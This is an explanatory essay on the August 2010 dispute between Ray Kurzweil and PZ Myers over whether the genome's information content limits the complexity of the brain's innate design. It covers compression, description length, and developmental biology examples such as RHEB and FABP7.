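# The 2010 dispute between Ray Kurzweil and PZ Myers over whether the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design

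## The August 2010 exchange and the ideas it rests on

In August 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers publicly disagreed about what the human genome, the full set of DNA that a person inherits, can reveal about the brain's complexity. Kurzweil argued that the genome contains rather little information by the standards of modern software, and that the brain's innate design (whatever organises it before and apart from learning) can therefore contain no more information than the genome. This claim, the genome bound, was one of his reasons for thinking that people could work out the brain's principles of operation by about 2030. Myers answered that the genome does not contain the brain's design, which arises only as the organism develops.

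In 2010 Kurzweil was a well-known inventor and an expert in speech recognition. His bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence. Myers was an associate professor at the University of Minnesota, Morris, and wrote a popular science blog. Kurzweil's forecasts had critics besides Myers. *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, mocked his 2005 prediction that computers would disappear into people's clothing by 2010.

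### From the June talk to Myers's second reply

Kurzweil had made the argument in public two months before the quarrel, in a talk at Harvard for the H+ Summit, a conference about altering human beings through technology. His own website announced the talk on 20 May in The Kurzweil Library's *Kurzweil to discuss the brain at H+ Summit* (2010). In the notice, Kurzweil said the world was "only two decades from fully modeling and simulating the human brain", which means about 2030. He spoke on Sunday 13 June, according to Science Cheerleader's *Your future buckle up and put both hands on the wheel*, a blog post by another speaker.

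A listener's notes on the talk, published by the think tank IEET, outline the argument. Kurzweil was answering the science writer John Horgan, who, by Kurzweil's account, had said the brain was impossible to simulate because the program would need a quadrillion lines of code. Kurzweil argued that everything in the brain comes from the genome, which is far too small to hold that many lines. He put the maximum at half a million. He answered the obvious objection, that the brain has trillions of connections, by saying that they are highly redundant.

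On 12 August Kurzweil announced a talk, "The Mind and How to Build One", which he gave on 14 August at the Singularity Summit, a conference about the prospect of machines that surpass people. Priya Ganapati covered it for the magazine *Wired*, and the technology site Gizmodo reprinted her report under the headline *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*. She reported Kurzweil's estimate that the genome's 800 million bytes can be compressed to 50 million, that half of those are for the brain, and that this half amounts to a million lines of code. Terry Sejnowski, who headed the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, told her he agreed that a million lines might be enough.

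Gizmodo's copy had the wrong date in both its headline and its first sentence, which put the achievement "only a decade away". Other people who linked to *Wired*'s report in the same few days saw a different version. The science writer Rennie (2010), in *How to Build a Brain Wrong*, quoted the opening sentence on 17 August with "two decades" in it, and the next day *Kurzweil vs. Myers* (2010), a MetaFilter discussion thread, gave the headline with 2030. It is unclear whether Gizmodo changed the date or copied an early version that *Wired* later corrected. One commenter in the MetaFilter thread still complained that Kurzweil was predicting success in ten years, although the headline there had the right year.

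Myers published his attack, *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, on Tuesday 17 August. Gizmodo reprinted it too, with an introduction that again gave the year as 2020. Myers took Kurzweil's claim to be that people would reverse-engineer the brain within a decade. He compared Kurzweil to the alternative-medicine celebrity Deepak Chopra and said that the whole argument rested on a false premise. The technology forum Slashdot linked to the post the same day in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* (2010), which drew 830 comments.

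Myers objected to a premise stated in one sentence of the *Wired* report, which he put in bold type: "The design of the brain is in the genome." Rennie singled out the same sentence, then decided that Myers had already refuted it better than he could. Ganapati had introduced the passage as Kurzweil's explanation but did not put it in quotation marks, so both critics were responding to a reporter's paraphrase. The paraphrase was probably fair. According to notes from June that IEET published, Kurzweil said that the genome encodes everything in the human brain, and it would be odd for two listeners at two talks to make the same mistake.

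The term "reverse-engineer" caused a second misunderstanding. Myers took it to mean writing software that simulates every function of the brain, and he assumed that the programmers would start from the genome. They would then first have to compute what each protein does from its sequence, and Myers predicted that nobody would manage this for even one unknown protein by 2020. Ganapati's *Wired* report did quote Kurzweil directly as saying that the real objective was to understand the brain's principle of operation, and not necessarily "to build a grand simulation". But Myers had some excuse for his reading, because she had opened by referring to simulating the brain on computers, as Kurzweil himself had in the May notice.

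Aaron Saenz, who covered the summit for the technology site Singularity Hub, thought Myers's attack was unfair. According to Science 2.0, he objected that Myers had relied on an attendee's summary instead of the talk itself, and that the summary misquoted Kurzweil in several places and generalised loosely in others. The Science 2.0 blogger, who had spoken at the June conference and heard Kurzweil there, recommended the video of Kurzweil's June talk to anyone who wanted to join the argument, because it covered many of the disputed ideas.

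Kurzweil answered on 20 August. He first corrected the date, noting that he had said two decades, not one, and complained that Myers had not been at the talk and had relied on "erroneous press reports". In the passage that Science 2.0 reproduced, he denied ever proposing to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He had not listed the genome among the methods for that work, which included molecular studies of single neurons, scans of the connections between them, and studies of how clusters of neurons function. He had brought up the genome to show that the brain's design is less complex than people like Horgan supposed. He described this as one of several arguments, based on information theory, which he said Myers did not understand. He also stated the genome bound more carefully than the *Wired* report had, saying that the information in the genome constrains the information in the brain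 *before* the brain interacts with its environment.

Readers disagreed about how much the correction fixed. In the comments on Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers*, one reader argued that Myers had attacked a straw man created by the media. Another had looked for the talk online, found only videos from earlier summits, and told Kurzweil to publish it so that people could argue about what he had said. A third conceded that Myers might have mischaracterised the thesis but pointed out that Kurzweil had repeated its most important part, the claim that the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design.

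The next day Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, dismissed the question of the date with "I don't care". He wrote that he had never made an issue of it and had even said that it made no difference. Gizmodo's copy of his first post lacks that remark and ties his own prediction to 2020, though his argument against the premise would be the same with either year. He objected to the forecast because Kurzweil gave no measure of how much people already knew about the brain, how much they needed to know, or how fast they were learning it, and so could have named any date. Myers acknowledged that Kurzweil was now clearly saying that decoding the genome would not by itself produce the brain's design. He rejected the remaining inference, from a small genome to a simple brain, as firmly as before.

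By 23 August the neurologist Steven Novella treated the date as a minor point and the supposed plan to derive the brain's design from the genome as a misunderstanding. In The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), he wrote that both men agreed one has to examine the brain to reverse-engineer it. They still disagreed about how much one can infer about the brain's complexity from the size of the genome.

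### Bits, genes and synapses

That question connects the biology of DNA to the mathematics of information through the bit. A bit is the amount of information that settles a choice between two equally likely options, such as heads or tails in a fair coin toss. Eight bits make a byte.

DNA is a long molecule made of two strands, each carrying a sequence of chemical units of four kinds, written as A, C, G and T. An A on one strand always faces a T on the other, and a C always faces a G. Two facing units form a base pair. Because each strand determines the other, a base pair carries no more information than a single letter. Identifying one of four letters takes two yes-or-no questions, so a base pair carries two bits. One copy of the human genome has about three billion base pairs, which comes to six billion bits, or 750 million bytes. Kurzweil rounded this up to 800 million.

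A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell copies into RNA, a closely related molecule. For most of the genes that matter to this dispute, the cell then reads the RNA three letters at a time and strings together a protein, a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a particular shape, and proteins of different shapes carry out most of the cell's functions, such as speeding up its chemistry, building its structure and passing its signals.

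Nearly every cell in the body carries the same genes, yet a neuron is very different from a liver cell, largely because the two use different genes. Regulatory DNA controls which genes a cell uses. Certain proteins attach to stretches of this DNA and switch a gene on or off, or turn its output up or down. Myers described this part of the genome as "bits of conditional logic", under which a cell makes a given protein if some proteins are present and others are absent. Signals from neighbouring cells alter which proteins are present, so how a cell uses its DNA depends on its location and history.

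A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a junction across which one neuron passes a signal to another. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience, so neuroscientists think they store much of what a brain has learned. Ganapati reported that the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, has about 22 billion neurons and 220 trillion synapses. By those figures, an average neuron has about ten thousand synapses, and the cortex has more than 36,000 synapses for every bit in the genome. The genome could not list them individually, and neither Kurzweil nor Myers thought it did. Kurzweil attributed the gap to repetition in the brain's wiring, while Myers attributed it to what development adds.

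### Compression and description length

Lossless compression rewrites data in fewer bits so that the original can be recovered exactly. A zip program, for example, looks for regularities and replaces the second occurrence of a long passage with a short instruction to copy the first. The human genome has many repeated passages, and Kurzweil relied on them to get from 800 million bytes to 50 million.

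The theoretical limit of such shortening is the data's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, which is the size of the shortest program that produces the data in some fixed programming language. For example, a text of "AC" repeated a million times has two million letters and takes up half a million bytes at two bits a letter, but the 19-character Python program `print("AC"*1000000)` produces all of it.

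A text of a million letters chosen at random from A, C, G and T is half as long and fills a quarter of a million bytes. Almost certainly no program much smaller than that will produce it, because it has no pattern to exploit. There are far fewer short programs than long texts, so most long texts have no short program that produces them. Of all texts of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

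Description length therefore measures how much information it takes to specify a thing exactly, not how useful the thing is. A page of random letters has a greater description length than a page of Shakespeare. No method can compute description length in general, but compressing a file gives an upper limit. The file's description length is at most about the size of the compressed version plus the size of the program that unpacks it, and a better compression program might shrink the file further.

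The definition refers to a fixed language, but the choice of language makes only a limited difference. Suppose we have the shortest program for a text in language B. We can get a program for the same text in language A by writing an interpreter in A that reads and carries out B's instructions, then putting the B program after it. The description length in A therefore exceeds the description length in B by at most the size of the interpreter. The same holds in the other direction, so |K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c, where K_A(x) and K_B(x) are the description lengths of the text x in the two languages and the constant c depends on the languages but not on x.

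If the interpreter takes a million bytes, the choice of language hardly matters for a text whose description runs to billions of bytes, but it can matter more than everything else together when the description is only a thousand bytes. A commenter in the MetaFilter thread raised this difficulty against Kurzweil on 18 August, without the mathematics. He argued that DNA is a program that runs on a cell, and that a cell is a far more complicated processor than any that people have built, so the same program might need vastly more bits on an ordinary computer. In the theorem's terms, c might be very large when A is a computer's language and B is the cell's. The theorem proves that c is finite but doesn't give its size.

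## Kurzweil's case that the brain's design is small

In his 2010 talks, Kurzweil used the genome to refute John Horgan's supposed estimate of how many lines of code a simulated brain would need. The estimate is a quadrillion in IEET's notes on the June talk and a trillion in a rough transcript of it, Kurzweil's *The Power of Hierarchical Thinking*.

### What Horgan wrote

Horgan seems to have written neither. Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, an article for IEEE Spectrum's special issue on the singularity, gave the brain 100 billion neurons, each linked to as many as 100,000 others, for a total of "quadrillions of connections". He kept that figure in a later version, Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. Neither article gives a number of lines of code, so the figure for connections was probably misreported as one for code at some point between the first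 article and the talk. Kurzweil appears to have had that article in mind. He joked that the picture Horgan had used to show the brain's complexity was a computer simulation, and the article credits its picture to a Swiss company called Visualbiotech, which is consistent with his description.

Horgan's own objection was that nobody knows the neural code, the rules by which the firing of neurons becomes perceptions, memories and intentions. He also cited the neurobiologist Steven Rose, who imagined a machine that records everything in his brain as he watches a red bus come down the street. Rose thought the recording would not reveal what he felt, because his response depended on his brain's whole history, including a bus that nearly ran him over as a child. The size of the genome does not answer Horgan, because even a short program can be one that nobody knows how to write.

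Kurzweil's argument works better against a claim made in 2011 by Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves, who wrote that evolution had precisely shaped every structure in the brain to do a particular thing. In his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil replied that such a blueprint would need hundreds of trillions of bytes, while the genome has 750 million. This is the strongest form of his argument, because it holds despite almost any mistake in the rest of his arithmetic. Even if the genome isn't compressed and every letter of it concerns the brain, a list with one byte for each of 100 trillion connections would be more than 130,000 times too long to fit. The DNA therefore can't contain an itemised plan for most of the connections. Allen and Greaves could accept this, since they credited "environmental factors" as well as evolution with refining the circuits.

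### From the genome to a million lines

Kurzweil also wanted to show that the innate design is small enough for engineers to work with. He needed several premises for this, any of which could be false even if the others were true.

Kurzweil holds that the genome contains the structural plan of the brain, as it does for the rest of the body. He allows for epigenetic information, which includes molecules that act on DNA and affect which genes a cell uses, but thinks it adds little to the total. He leaves out what a brain learns from experience because his claim is about the system that does the learning. Ganapati reported him as saying that even a perfect simulation of the brain would do nothing until someone trained it and filled it with knowledge.

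Then there is the genome bound itself. The brain, Kurzweil wrote in 2012, "cannot contain more design information than the genome". He offered this as though it were obvious, and for one kind of process it is. Suppose that a computer runs a program of n bits, with no random numbers and no outside input, and that the program prints a very long text. The text's description length is then at most about n bits, however intricate it looks, because the program is itself a description of it. If a body grows from its genome in the same way, then

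K(innate design) ≤ K(genome) + c

where K is description length and c is the cost of describing the cell machinery and the physical laws that carry out the genome's instructions. Kurzweil's judgement about epigenetic information is in effect a bet that c is small. The inequality sets a ceiling and gives no estimate of what lies beneath it. Kurzweil thinks the part that matters for intelligence lies well beneath it, since much of the brain's share of the genome concerns the biological needs of neurons and not the way they process information.

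In August 2010, Kurzweil reduced the genome from 800 million bytes to 50 million, a sixteenth of its size. He attributed half of that to the brain and converted the resulting 25 million bytes into lines of code. Ganapati's report does not include his basis for choosing half. In 2012, Kurzweil still put the share at roughly half in his main text, but called it the majority in a note.

Biologists can dispute the 50 million bytes, but Kurzweil's conversion of bytes into lines of code is a separate problem, because lines hold varying amounts of information. A million lines from 25 million bytes works out at 25 bytes, or 25 typed characters, per line. In June Kurzweil had said that 25 million bytes made perhaps half a million lines, which is 50 bytes per line. Both rates divide compressed bytes by lines of uncompressed code. Ordinary source code often shrinks to a quarter of its size when compressed,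 so 25 million compressed bytes correspond to something like two to four million lines. The correction makes no difference in a dispute about trillions, but it matters to anyone using the figure to estimate how many programmers the job would take.

Terry Sejnowski was the only neuroscientist Ganapati reported as agreeing with Kurzweil's estimate of a million lines of code. She paraphrased him and gave no reasons, so he may have accepted Kurzweil's argument from the genome, or he may have found the estimate plausible on other grounds. She also reported that he agreed about what it would take to simulate a brain, which is more than Kurzweil said he was trying to do. Myers still said he was "very disappointed" in Sejnowski.

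Kurzweil's last premise is that people can handle a design of this size. For years he told audiences, and argued in several disputes, that the information in the genome takes up less room than Microsoft Word. In a talk on brain scanning, Kurzweil (2006) used this point to answer the author and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who had mused that brains may always fall just short of what it takes to understand themselves. On that view, any system clever enough to understand our brains would have a more complicated brain of its own to understand. Kurzweil replied that the brain looks much more complex than it is. To predict success by 2030, he also needed his forecasts of exponential growth in computing and brain scanning, which do not depend on the genome.

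### How the estimate moved

Kurzweil gave several estimates other than 50 million bytes before 2010. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) put the genome's useful information at 23 million bytes. He repeated the number in Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, from 2002, and said that routine data compression reaches it by shrinking the genome about thirtyfold. The same year, in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), published in Partisan Review, he said that the genome that specifies the brain has only twelve million bytes. That text also misstates 800 million bytes as 800 billion, so its numbers call for some caution. By 2006 he was giving a range of 30 to 100 million. In another talk, Kurzweil (2007) said 50 to 100 million, and in June 2010 he said 50 million "or maybe 25 million".

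Kurzweil's figure rose between 2001 and 2007, although better compression programs should have lowered it. He most likely changed his mind about what to count. In 2001 he spoke only of what was left after the redundancies were removed. In 2007 he stressed that his total included so-called junk DNA, which codes for no protein, because it affects which genes a cell uses.

A long endnote in *How to Create a Mind* supports this reading, because one of Kurzweil's two estimates of the size there almost exactly matches the old numbers. He started with 26,000 genes that code for proteins, each with 3,000 letters of useful sequence, which makes 78 million letters, or about 20 million bytes. Cells read these letters in groups of three, and the 64 possible groups have only 21 meanings: twenty amino acids and a signal to stop. Picking one group out of 64 takes 6 bits, while picking one meaning out of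 21 takes about 4.4, so he cut the total by 27 per cent, to about 15 million bytes. Ordinary compression reduced it to 12 million. He then estimated that the DNA controlling the genes holds about as much information again, which gives 24 million bytes.

The method yields 12 million and then 24 million, close to the 12 million and 23 million Kurzweil had given a decade before. He does not say that he got the early figures this way, and the 12 million of 2002 could equally be the brain's half of the 23 million. Still, a gene count accounts for them better than the thirtyfold compression he described at the time. The gene count has weak points too. Kurzweil assumed, without counting, that the controlling DNA held as much information as the rest. And merging the groups that share a meaning is not lossless, because unpacking the result would recover the proteins but not the original DNA.

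His other method starts from the whole genome. Citing a 2001 paper by Hisahiko Sato and colleagues, Kurzweil estimated that standard lossless compression can shrink the genome by 90 per cent, to 80 million bytes. He also argued that the DNA outside the genes seems to do rather little for its length, so a shorter program could probably do the same job. He could not reliably say how much shorter, and settled on a range of 30 to 100 million bytes, with the upper end assuming compression alone.

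So no compression program produced the figure of 50 million bytes. It falls within the range but below the 80 million that Kurzweil credited to lossless compression, and to reach it he has to assume that a shorter sequence would work as well in a living cell. That assumption may be correct. But in the version Ganapati reported, redundancy and lossless compression are enough to reach 50 million. Kurzweil's endnote doesn't support that claim, though he repeated it in the main text of the same book.

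### A hundred trillion connections from a small source

In his 2001 reply to Lanier on the website Edge, Kurzweil asked how so small a genome could produce a brain with 100 trillion connections, when describing the connections alone would take a million times as much information. He answered that the genome specifies a set of processes that produce the connections. These processes begin with a good deal of randomness and then self-organise, which means that the parts adjust to one another and to incoming signals until useful patterns form, without a plan that assigns each part its place. In 2002 he compared this to a very short computer program that imitates evolution by varying candidate solutions at random and keeping the ones that work. Such a program can produce something far more complex than itself.

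By 2006 Kurzweil was illustrating this with the Mandelbrot set. A point C in the plane belongs to the set if Z stays within limits when it starts at zero and is repeatedly replaced by Z² + C. With C = −1, Z alternates between −1 and 0, so −1 is in the set. With C = 1, Z runs 1, 2, 5, 26 and grows without end, so 1 is not. The set is an intricate shape, with new detail at every magnification. Kurzweil pointed out that its image could fill billions of bytes, depending on the resolution, while the formula Z = Z² + C has six characters. He said in June 2010 that the brain's formula is longer, perhaps 25 million letters, but he thought the relationship was the same.

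Six characters is an undercount, because a working program also has to specify where to start, when to stop and how to draw the result, but it would still need only a few hundred. The Mandelbrot image is therefore simple in the sense of description length, and the analogy shows that something can look endlessly complicated and still have a short description.

Unlike a brain, the Mandelbrot program takes no input, uses no randomness and draws the same picture every time. Kurzweil knew this, and so he called the brain a "probabilistic recursive fractal". A fractal has patterns within patterns at every scale, a recursive process applies its rule repeatedly to its own results, and "probabilistic" means that each repetition varies at random within limits set by the rule. Repetition makes a brain look complex without lengthening its shortest description. Chance and experience do lengthen it, since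 no short program will reproduce the particular accidents in one person's wiring or that person's memories. In his talks, Kurzweil tends not to distinguish repetition from chance and experience. In 2002 he said that once a brain has organised itself, "the program has multiplied the size of its information", which is true only if one counts information from outside the program.

Kurzweil was clearer in 2007, when he distinguished the mature brain from the brain's design. He put the mature brain at thousands of trillions of bytes and said the design was a billion times simpler, though his own figures give a ratio somewhere between ten million and two hundred million. The genome bound concerns only the design, so the accidents of growth and the contents of memory don't count against it. But this also makes the claim narrower than it sounds. His letter of 20 August 2010 carefully limits the claim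 to the brain before it interacts with its environment, but even that is too strong if taken literally, because random wiring laid down before birth is information too. The genome can limit only the instructions for building the brain, including those about how much to leave to chance.

### Looking at the brain instead of the genome

The letter also described a more direct way to judge the size of the design, which is to see how much of the brain repeats. Kurzweil's favourite example was the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps with skills such as walking and catching a ball and contains more than half of the brain's neurons. He said in 2007 that its trillions of tangled connections look vastly complex, but that the genome only has to specify four types of neuron, a way of wiring them into a module, an instruction to repeat the module ten billion times, and limits on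 the random variation between copies. He estimated this information at a few thousand bytes in 2006 and a few tens of thousands in 2007.

Kurzweil made a similar claim about the cortex. In the June 2010 talk he described it as about a billion copies of one module, each of which recognises a pattern and passes its result to modules higher up. The same kind of module would pick out the crossbar of a capital A at a low level and irony or humour at a higher one. By 2012 he had lowered the number to hundreds of millions, but he had also found support for the general idea. He quoted Dharmendra Modha, who led IBM's work on brain-like computing, on the "great deal of repeating structure" that anatomists find within a single brain, and cited new scans by Van Wedeen and colleagues in which the connections of the cortex formed an orderly grid. Kurzweil compared the brain to a forest, where every branch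 of every tree is different but the concept of the forest is, he thought, simpler than the concept of a tree. In the same way, a single neuron might be more complex than the overall structure of the cortex.

Kurzweil's argument from repetition is partly independent of his argument from the genome. A brain made of repeated modules would still have a compact design if the genome held ten times as much information as he supposed, and the genome would still limit the design's complexity if the cortex were less uniform than he believed. But his estimate of how many bytes the cerebellum's design requires relied on his claim that only a few genes control its wiring.

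The evidence for the cerebellum was fairly good but limited. Kurzweil reported that researchers had simulated it and that the simulation performed much like people on tests of skill formation. He acknowledged that this did not prove the model perfect, and that the simulation had far fewer neurons than the real cerebellum. The harder question is how much of the brain resembles the cerebellum, whose wiring is unusually regular. Kurzweil himself had said in 2002 that the brain is really hundreds of regions, each with its own neurons, patterns of connection and principles of operation. His estimate could accommodate this variety. If each of 300 regions needed 30,000 bytes, the total would be 9 million, well within the 25 million he allowed for the whole brain. But the 30,000-byte figure is for the cerebellum, and he offered no comparable count for the regions that differ most from it. Myers dismissed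 the general argument that the brain is less complex than people thought as "bogus".

### What he said he had not claimed

Older texts support Kurzweil's denial that he had ever proposed to work out the brain from the genome. Myers acknowledged the denial with the words "now at least", hinting that Kurzweil had retreated. But in 2001 Kurzweil had told Lanier that nobody would program human intelligence link by link, or get it by setting up a huge evolutionary algorithm and waiting. He expected researchers to model the brain's regions one after another, using scans and studies of neurons, and to build the methods they found into machines. In the same reply he predicted the software for around 2030, which matches the two decades he insisted on in 2010.

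The misunderstanding continued after the quarrel. In 2012 Kurzweil complained that Allen had portrayed him as planning to scan a brain in fine detail and simulate all of it from the bottom up, without understanding how it processes information. "This is not my proposition," he wrote. He wanted to understand how each type of neuron works, find out how the modules connect, and use the resulting methods to guide the design of intelligent systems.

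Myers thought that even the corrected version left the question of method "dangling". He recommended studying the brain through physiology, molecular biology, genetics and development together, and expected "a long hard slog" in all four. The methods Kurzweil listed in the letter overlap with these, but he did not name development, which Myers thought had to be understood before anyone could say what a genome implies about a brain.

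## Myers's case that the genome does not contain the brain's design

Myers, who studied how nervous systems develop, thought Kurzweil's arithmetic left out the most important stage, the development of a fertilised egg into a finished brain. In his first post, he described the genome as "a collection of molecular tools" together with the regulatory DNA that controls when cells use them. None of these tools is a plan of the brain, which forms as cells divide and respond to one another. Myers thought biologists understood only a tiny fraction of these interactions.

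Myers's argument is roughly that the proteins a young cell makes depend on its location and history. Those proteins alter the signals its neighbours receive, and the neighbours respond in turn. He pictured a few hundred billion cells doing this at once, each dependent on the others. The same stretch of DNA can have one effect in one place and another, or none, elsewhere. Someone with the full list of sequences would therefore still not have the brain's design.

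Myers added that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of the genome. Nobody could yet do even the early steps, such as working out a protein's folded shape from its sequence or calculating how it interacts with tens of thousands of other proteins. Myers was mistaken about Kurzweil's plan, which was to learn how brains work by studying brains. But Myers's account of development doesn't depend on that mistake. If interactions among cells supply part of the design, measuring the genome does not measure the whole design.

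In a note he added to his post, Myers called the brain a computer of sorts and said he saw no problem in principle with replicating it artificially.

### What RHEB and FABP7 do

To show how little a sequence reveals, Myers used two proteins that play a role in the human brain. He said he picked them at random from a US National Institutes of Health database.

RHEB is a protein of 184 amino acids that works as a switch. According to *RHEB/mTOR hyperactivity causes cortical malformations and epileptic seizures through increased axonal connectivity* (2021), it is on while it holds a small molecule called GTP and off once the GTP has become a related molecule, GDP. A group of proteins called the TSC complex triggers that change. When nutrients and growth signals reach the cell, they inhibit the TSC complex, so RHEB stays on and activates mTORC1, a cluster of proteins that makes the cell produce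 more protein and grow.

Myers pointed out that biologists learned this by changing one protein and measuring what happened to others. For example, they deleted the RHEB gene in mice and found that RHEB's activity limits how active mTOR, the cluster's central protein, can be in the brain. *mTOR pathway diseases*, a 2025 review, adds that mouse embryos need RHEB to survive the middle of gestation and that brains need it for myelination, the wrapping of nerve fibres in insulation. Mammals also have a protein with a similar sequence, "RHEB like 1", but it turned out to be unnecessary for myelination and for activating mTOR.

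A protein's sequence does give some clues to its function. The "RH" in RHEB stands for "Ras homolog", which means that its sequence resembles that of Ras, a well-studied switch. A biologist who had only the sequence could guess that RHEB is a switch too, but that guess relies on earlier experiments with Ras and doesn't show what RHEB switches on. Myers knew the protein as "Ras Homolog Enriched in Brain". In the US gene database, NCBI's *RHEB Ras homolog, mTORC1 binding*, updated in July 2026, gives an official name that refers instead to mTORC1, the partner that experiments revealed. The older name was misleading because cells throughout the body make RHEB.

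FABP7, a protein of only 132 amino acids that carries fatty acids inside cells, better illustrates what Myers meant by conditional logic. He quoted a summary of 2005 work by Anthony and colleagues on the mouse version of its gene. Radial glia, the embryonic cells that give rise to neurons, make no FABP7 without a site next to the gene where a protein called Cbf1 attaches. Mice that lack two of the Notch receptors make much less FABP7.

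Notch receptors sit on a cell's surface and respond to molecules on neighboring cells. When this happens, part of the receptor breaks off, moves into the nucleus and joins Cbf1, now usually called RBPJ, to switch genes on, according to *Reduced chromatin accessibility correlates with resistance to Notch activation* (2022). So whether a cell makes FABP7 depends partly on which cells are beside it. It also depends on other regulatory proteins, including Pax6, according to the 2023 review *FABP7*. Notch's effect varies too. It keeps radial glia dividing and stops them from becoming neurons, but it also controls how neurons mature.

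Later work on FABP7 produced a better example for Myers than the one he chose. Astrocytes, which support neurons, make the protein, but mature neurons do not. Yet in mice without the gene, neurons in part of the frontal cortex have fewer and shorter branches and fewer synapses. Normal neurons grown in a dish with astrocytes that lacked FABP7 also had stunted branches. *A Neural-Glial Model of the ApoE-SORT1-FABP7 Axis Tied to Sleep Disruption* (2025) describes both results. Nobody could tell from the gene's sequence that it affects cells that do not use it. Experiments have also linked FABP7 to sleep and pain perception, and according to *The Multifunctional Family of Mammalian Fatty Acid–Binding Proteins* (2023), the mechanisms "remain largely unknown".

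These examples are strong evidence that people cannot calculate what a gene does from its sequence alone, but much weaker evidence against Kurzweil's claim that the genome limits the complexity of the brain's design. Notch, Cbf1 and Pax6 are products of genes, so the surroundings that the FABP7 gene responds to are partly produced by other genes, which Kurzweil had also counted. A short set of instructions can have consequences that are very hard to foresee, as the formula for the Mandelbrot set does.

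The two proteins cast doubt on another of Kurzweil's assumptions, that much of the brain's share of the genome concerns the biological needs of neurons and not how they process information. RHEB seems to serve those biological needs, since it regulates growth. But *mTOR pathway diseases* describes three people with overactive forms of RHEB who had enlarged brains and severe to profound intellectual disability. In mice and zebrafish given the same mutations, neurons grew too large and did not migrate properly. Rapamycin, a drug that blocks mTORC1, corrected these effects.

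Kurzweil could reply that a faulty power supply also ruins a computer, yet nobody needs to understand power supplies to understand computation. The reply is fair, but it assumes we already know which parts of the brain are like the power supply. Finding out whether RHEB is one of them takes experiments of the kind Myers described.

### Twelve bytes and eight bytes

Myers also used the two proteins to ridicule Kurzweil's arithmetic. He wrote that Kurzweil pretended RHEB could be reduced to about 12 bytes of code and would compress FABP7 to 8 bytes. Kurzweil had given no figure for any single protein. Myers did not explain how he got these numbers, but the calculation is easy to reconstruct.

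Kurzweil had shrunk the genome from 800 million bytes to 50 million, a factor of 16. A text file with one letter per amino acid, at one byte per letter, takes 184 bytes for RHEB and 132 for FABP7. Dividing by 16 gives 11.5 and 8.25, which round to Myers's figures of 12 and 8. Starting from the DNA instead, with three letters per amino acid and two bits per letter, gives 138 and 99 bytes. Dividing those by 16 gives about 9 and 6, which do not match.

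The mistake was to apply the genome's average compression to a part of it that compresses far less. Suppose a hundred-page document has the same sentence on 99 pages and a list of telephone numbers on the last. A compression program will shrink the document enormously, but the telephone numbers will take up nearly as much room as before. The genome is a less extreme case. Dynomight (2025), in *How Much Information is in DNA?*, an essay for Asimov Press, puts repeated sequences at 50 to 60 per cent of human DNA. Only about 1 per cent consists of exons, the parts of genes that remain in the finished RNA. Kurzweil got his factor of 16 from the repeats and from a judgement that much of the DNA outside the genes does little. Neither reason applies to the protein-coding part of a gene.

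Computer scientists have tried hard to compress protein sequences, with little success. There are 20 amino acids, so the simplest code needs about 4.32 bits per amino acid. Nevill-Manning and Witten (1999), in *Protein is incompressible*, wrote a program that used evolution's tendency to replace an amino acid with a chemically similar one. It reached 4.11 bits on the proteins from 5,733 human genes, a saving of 5 per cent. The standard program gzip did worse than the simplest code, at 4.61 bits. Nevill-Manning and Witten suspected that proteins are hard to compress partly because their sequences are already compact and partly because mutation has scrambled them.

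Later programs do somewhat better. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2021), in *AC2*, used a small neural network to combine many predictions of the next amino acid and compressed human proteins to 3.72 bits per amino acid. At that average rate RHEB takes about 85 bytes and FABP7 about 61, more than seven times what Myers gave them. The DNA that codes for proteins is nearly as hard to compress. *Empirical Lossless Compression Bound of a Data Sequence* (2023) includes a test on a bacterial gene of 2,907 letters, which take 5,814 bits uncompressed. A model that grouped the letters in threes, as the cell does, still needed 5,278 bits.

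Kurzweil's figures for genes also contradict the 12-byte figure for RHEB. In his 2012 endnote, he reduced the DNA that codes for proteins from about 20 million bytes to 12 million. The same reduction would take RHEB from 138 bytes to about 83, very close to the AC2 program's estimate. Myers could not have known this in 2010, but he could have seen that a claim about the whole genome need not hold for each gene.

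Another critic, the blogger at Weird Things, also miscounted the bytes. In *whoops, ray manages to do it again…* (2010), he allowed two bytes for each letter of DNA, where two bits are enough, and so questioned Kurzweil's figure of 800 million bytes. He corrected this on 24 August but stood by the rest of his criticism.

Myers's main point about development hardly depends on the figure, because nobody could work out from either 12 or 85 bytes that RHEB activates mTORC1. The numbers only made Kurzweil's position look sillier than it was.

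### Program and data

Myers summarized his case for readers more familiar with computers than biology: "The genome is not the program; it's the data." He argued that the program is ontogeny, or development, which emerges from interactions between the regulatory parts of the genome and the environment and uses the data to build the features of a species.

The size of a data file sets no limit on the size of the program that reads it. A text file that contains one word takes up a few bytes, while the word processor that displays it may take up hundreds of millions. If the genome is only the data, then Kurzweil measured the wrong file. In terms of the inequality K(innate design) ≤ K(genome) + c, Myers was saying that c, the length of a description of whatever turns the genome into a body, is too important to ignore. The MetaFilter commenter who called DNA a program and the cell its processor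 raised the same worry with the opposite labels.

Myers's distinction is hard to apply to an actual cell. He counted the regulatory parts of the genome as part of the program, but they are DNA, and Kurzweil's 800 million bytes already include them. The genome also encodes most of the machinery that reads it. It does not encode physical law, the environment, or the starting state of the egg, which must be a working cell before it can read anything. Myers did not estimate how much these contribute to the design of a brain, which was the number his argument most needed.

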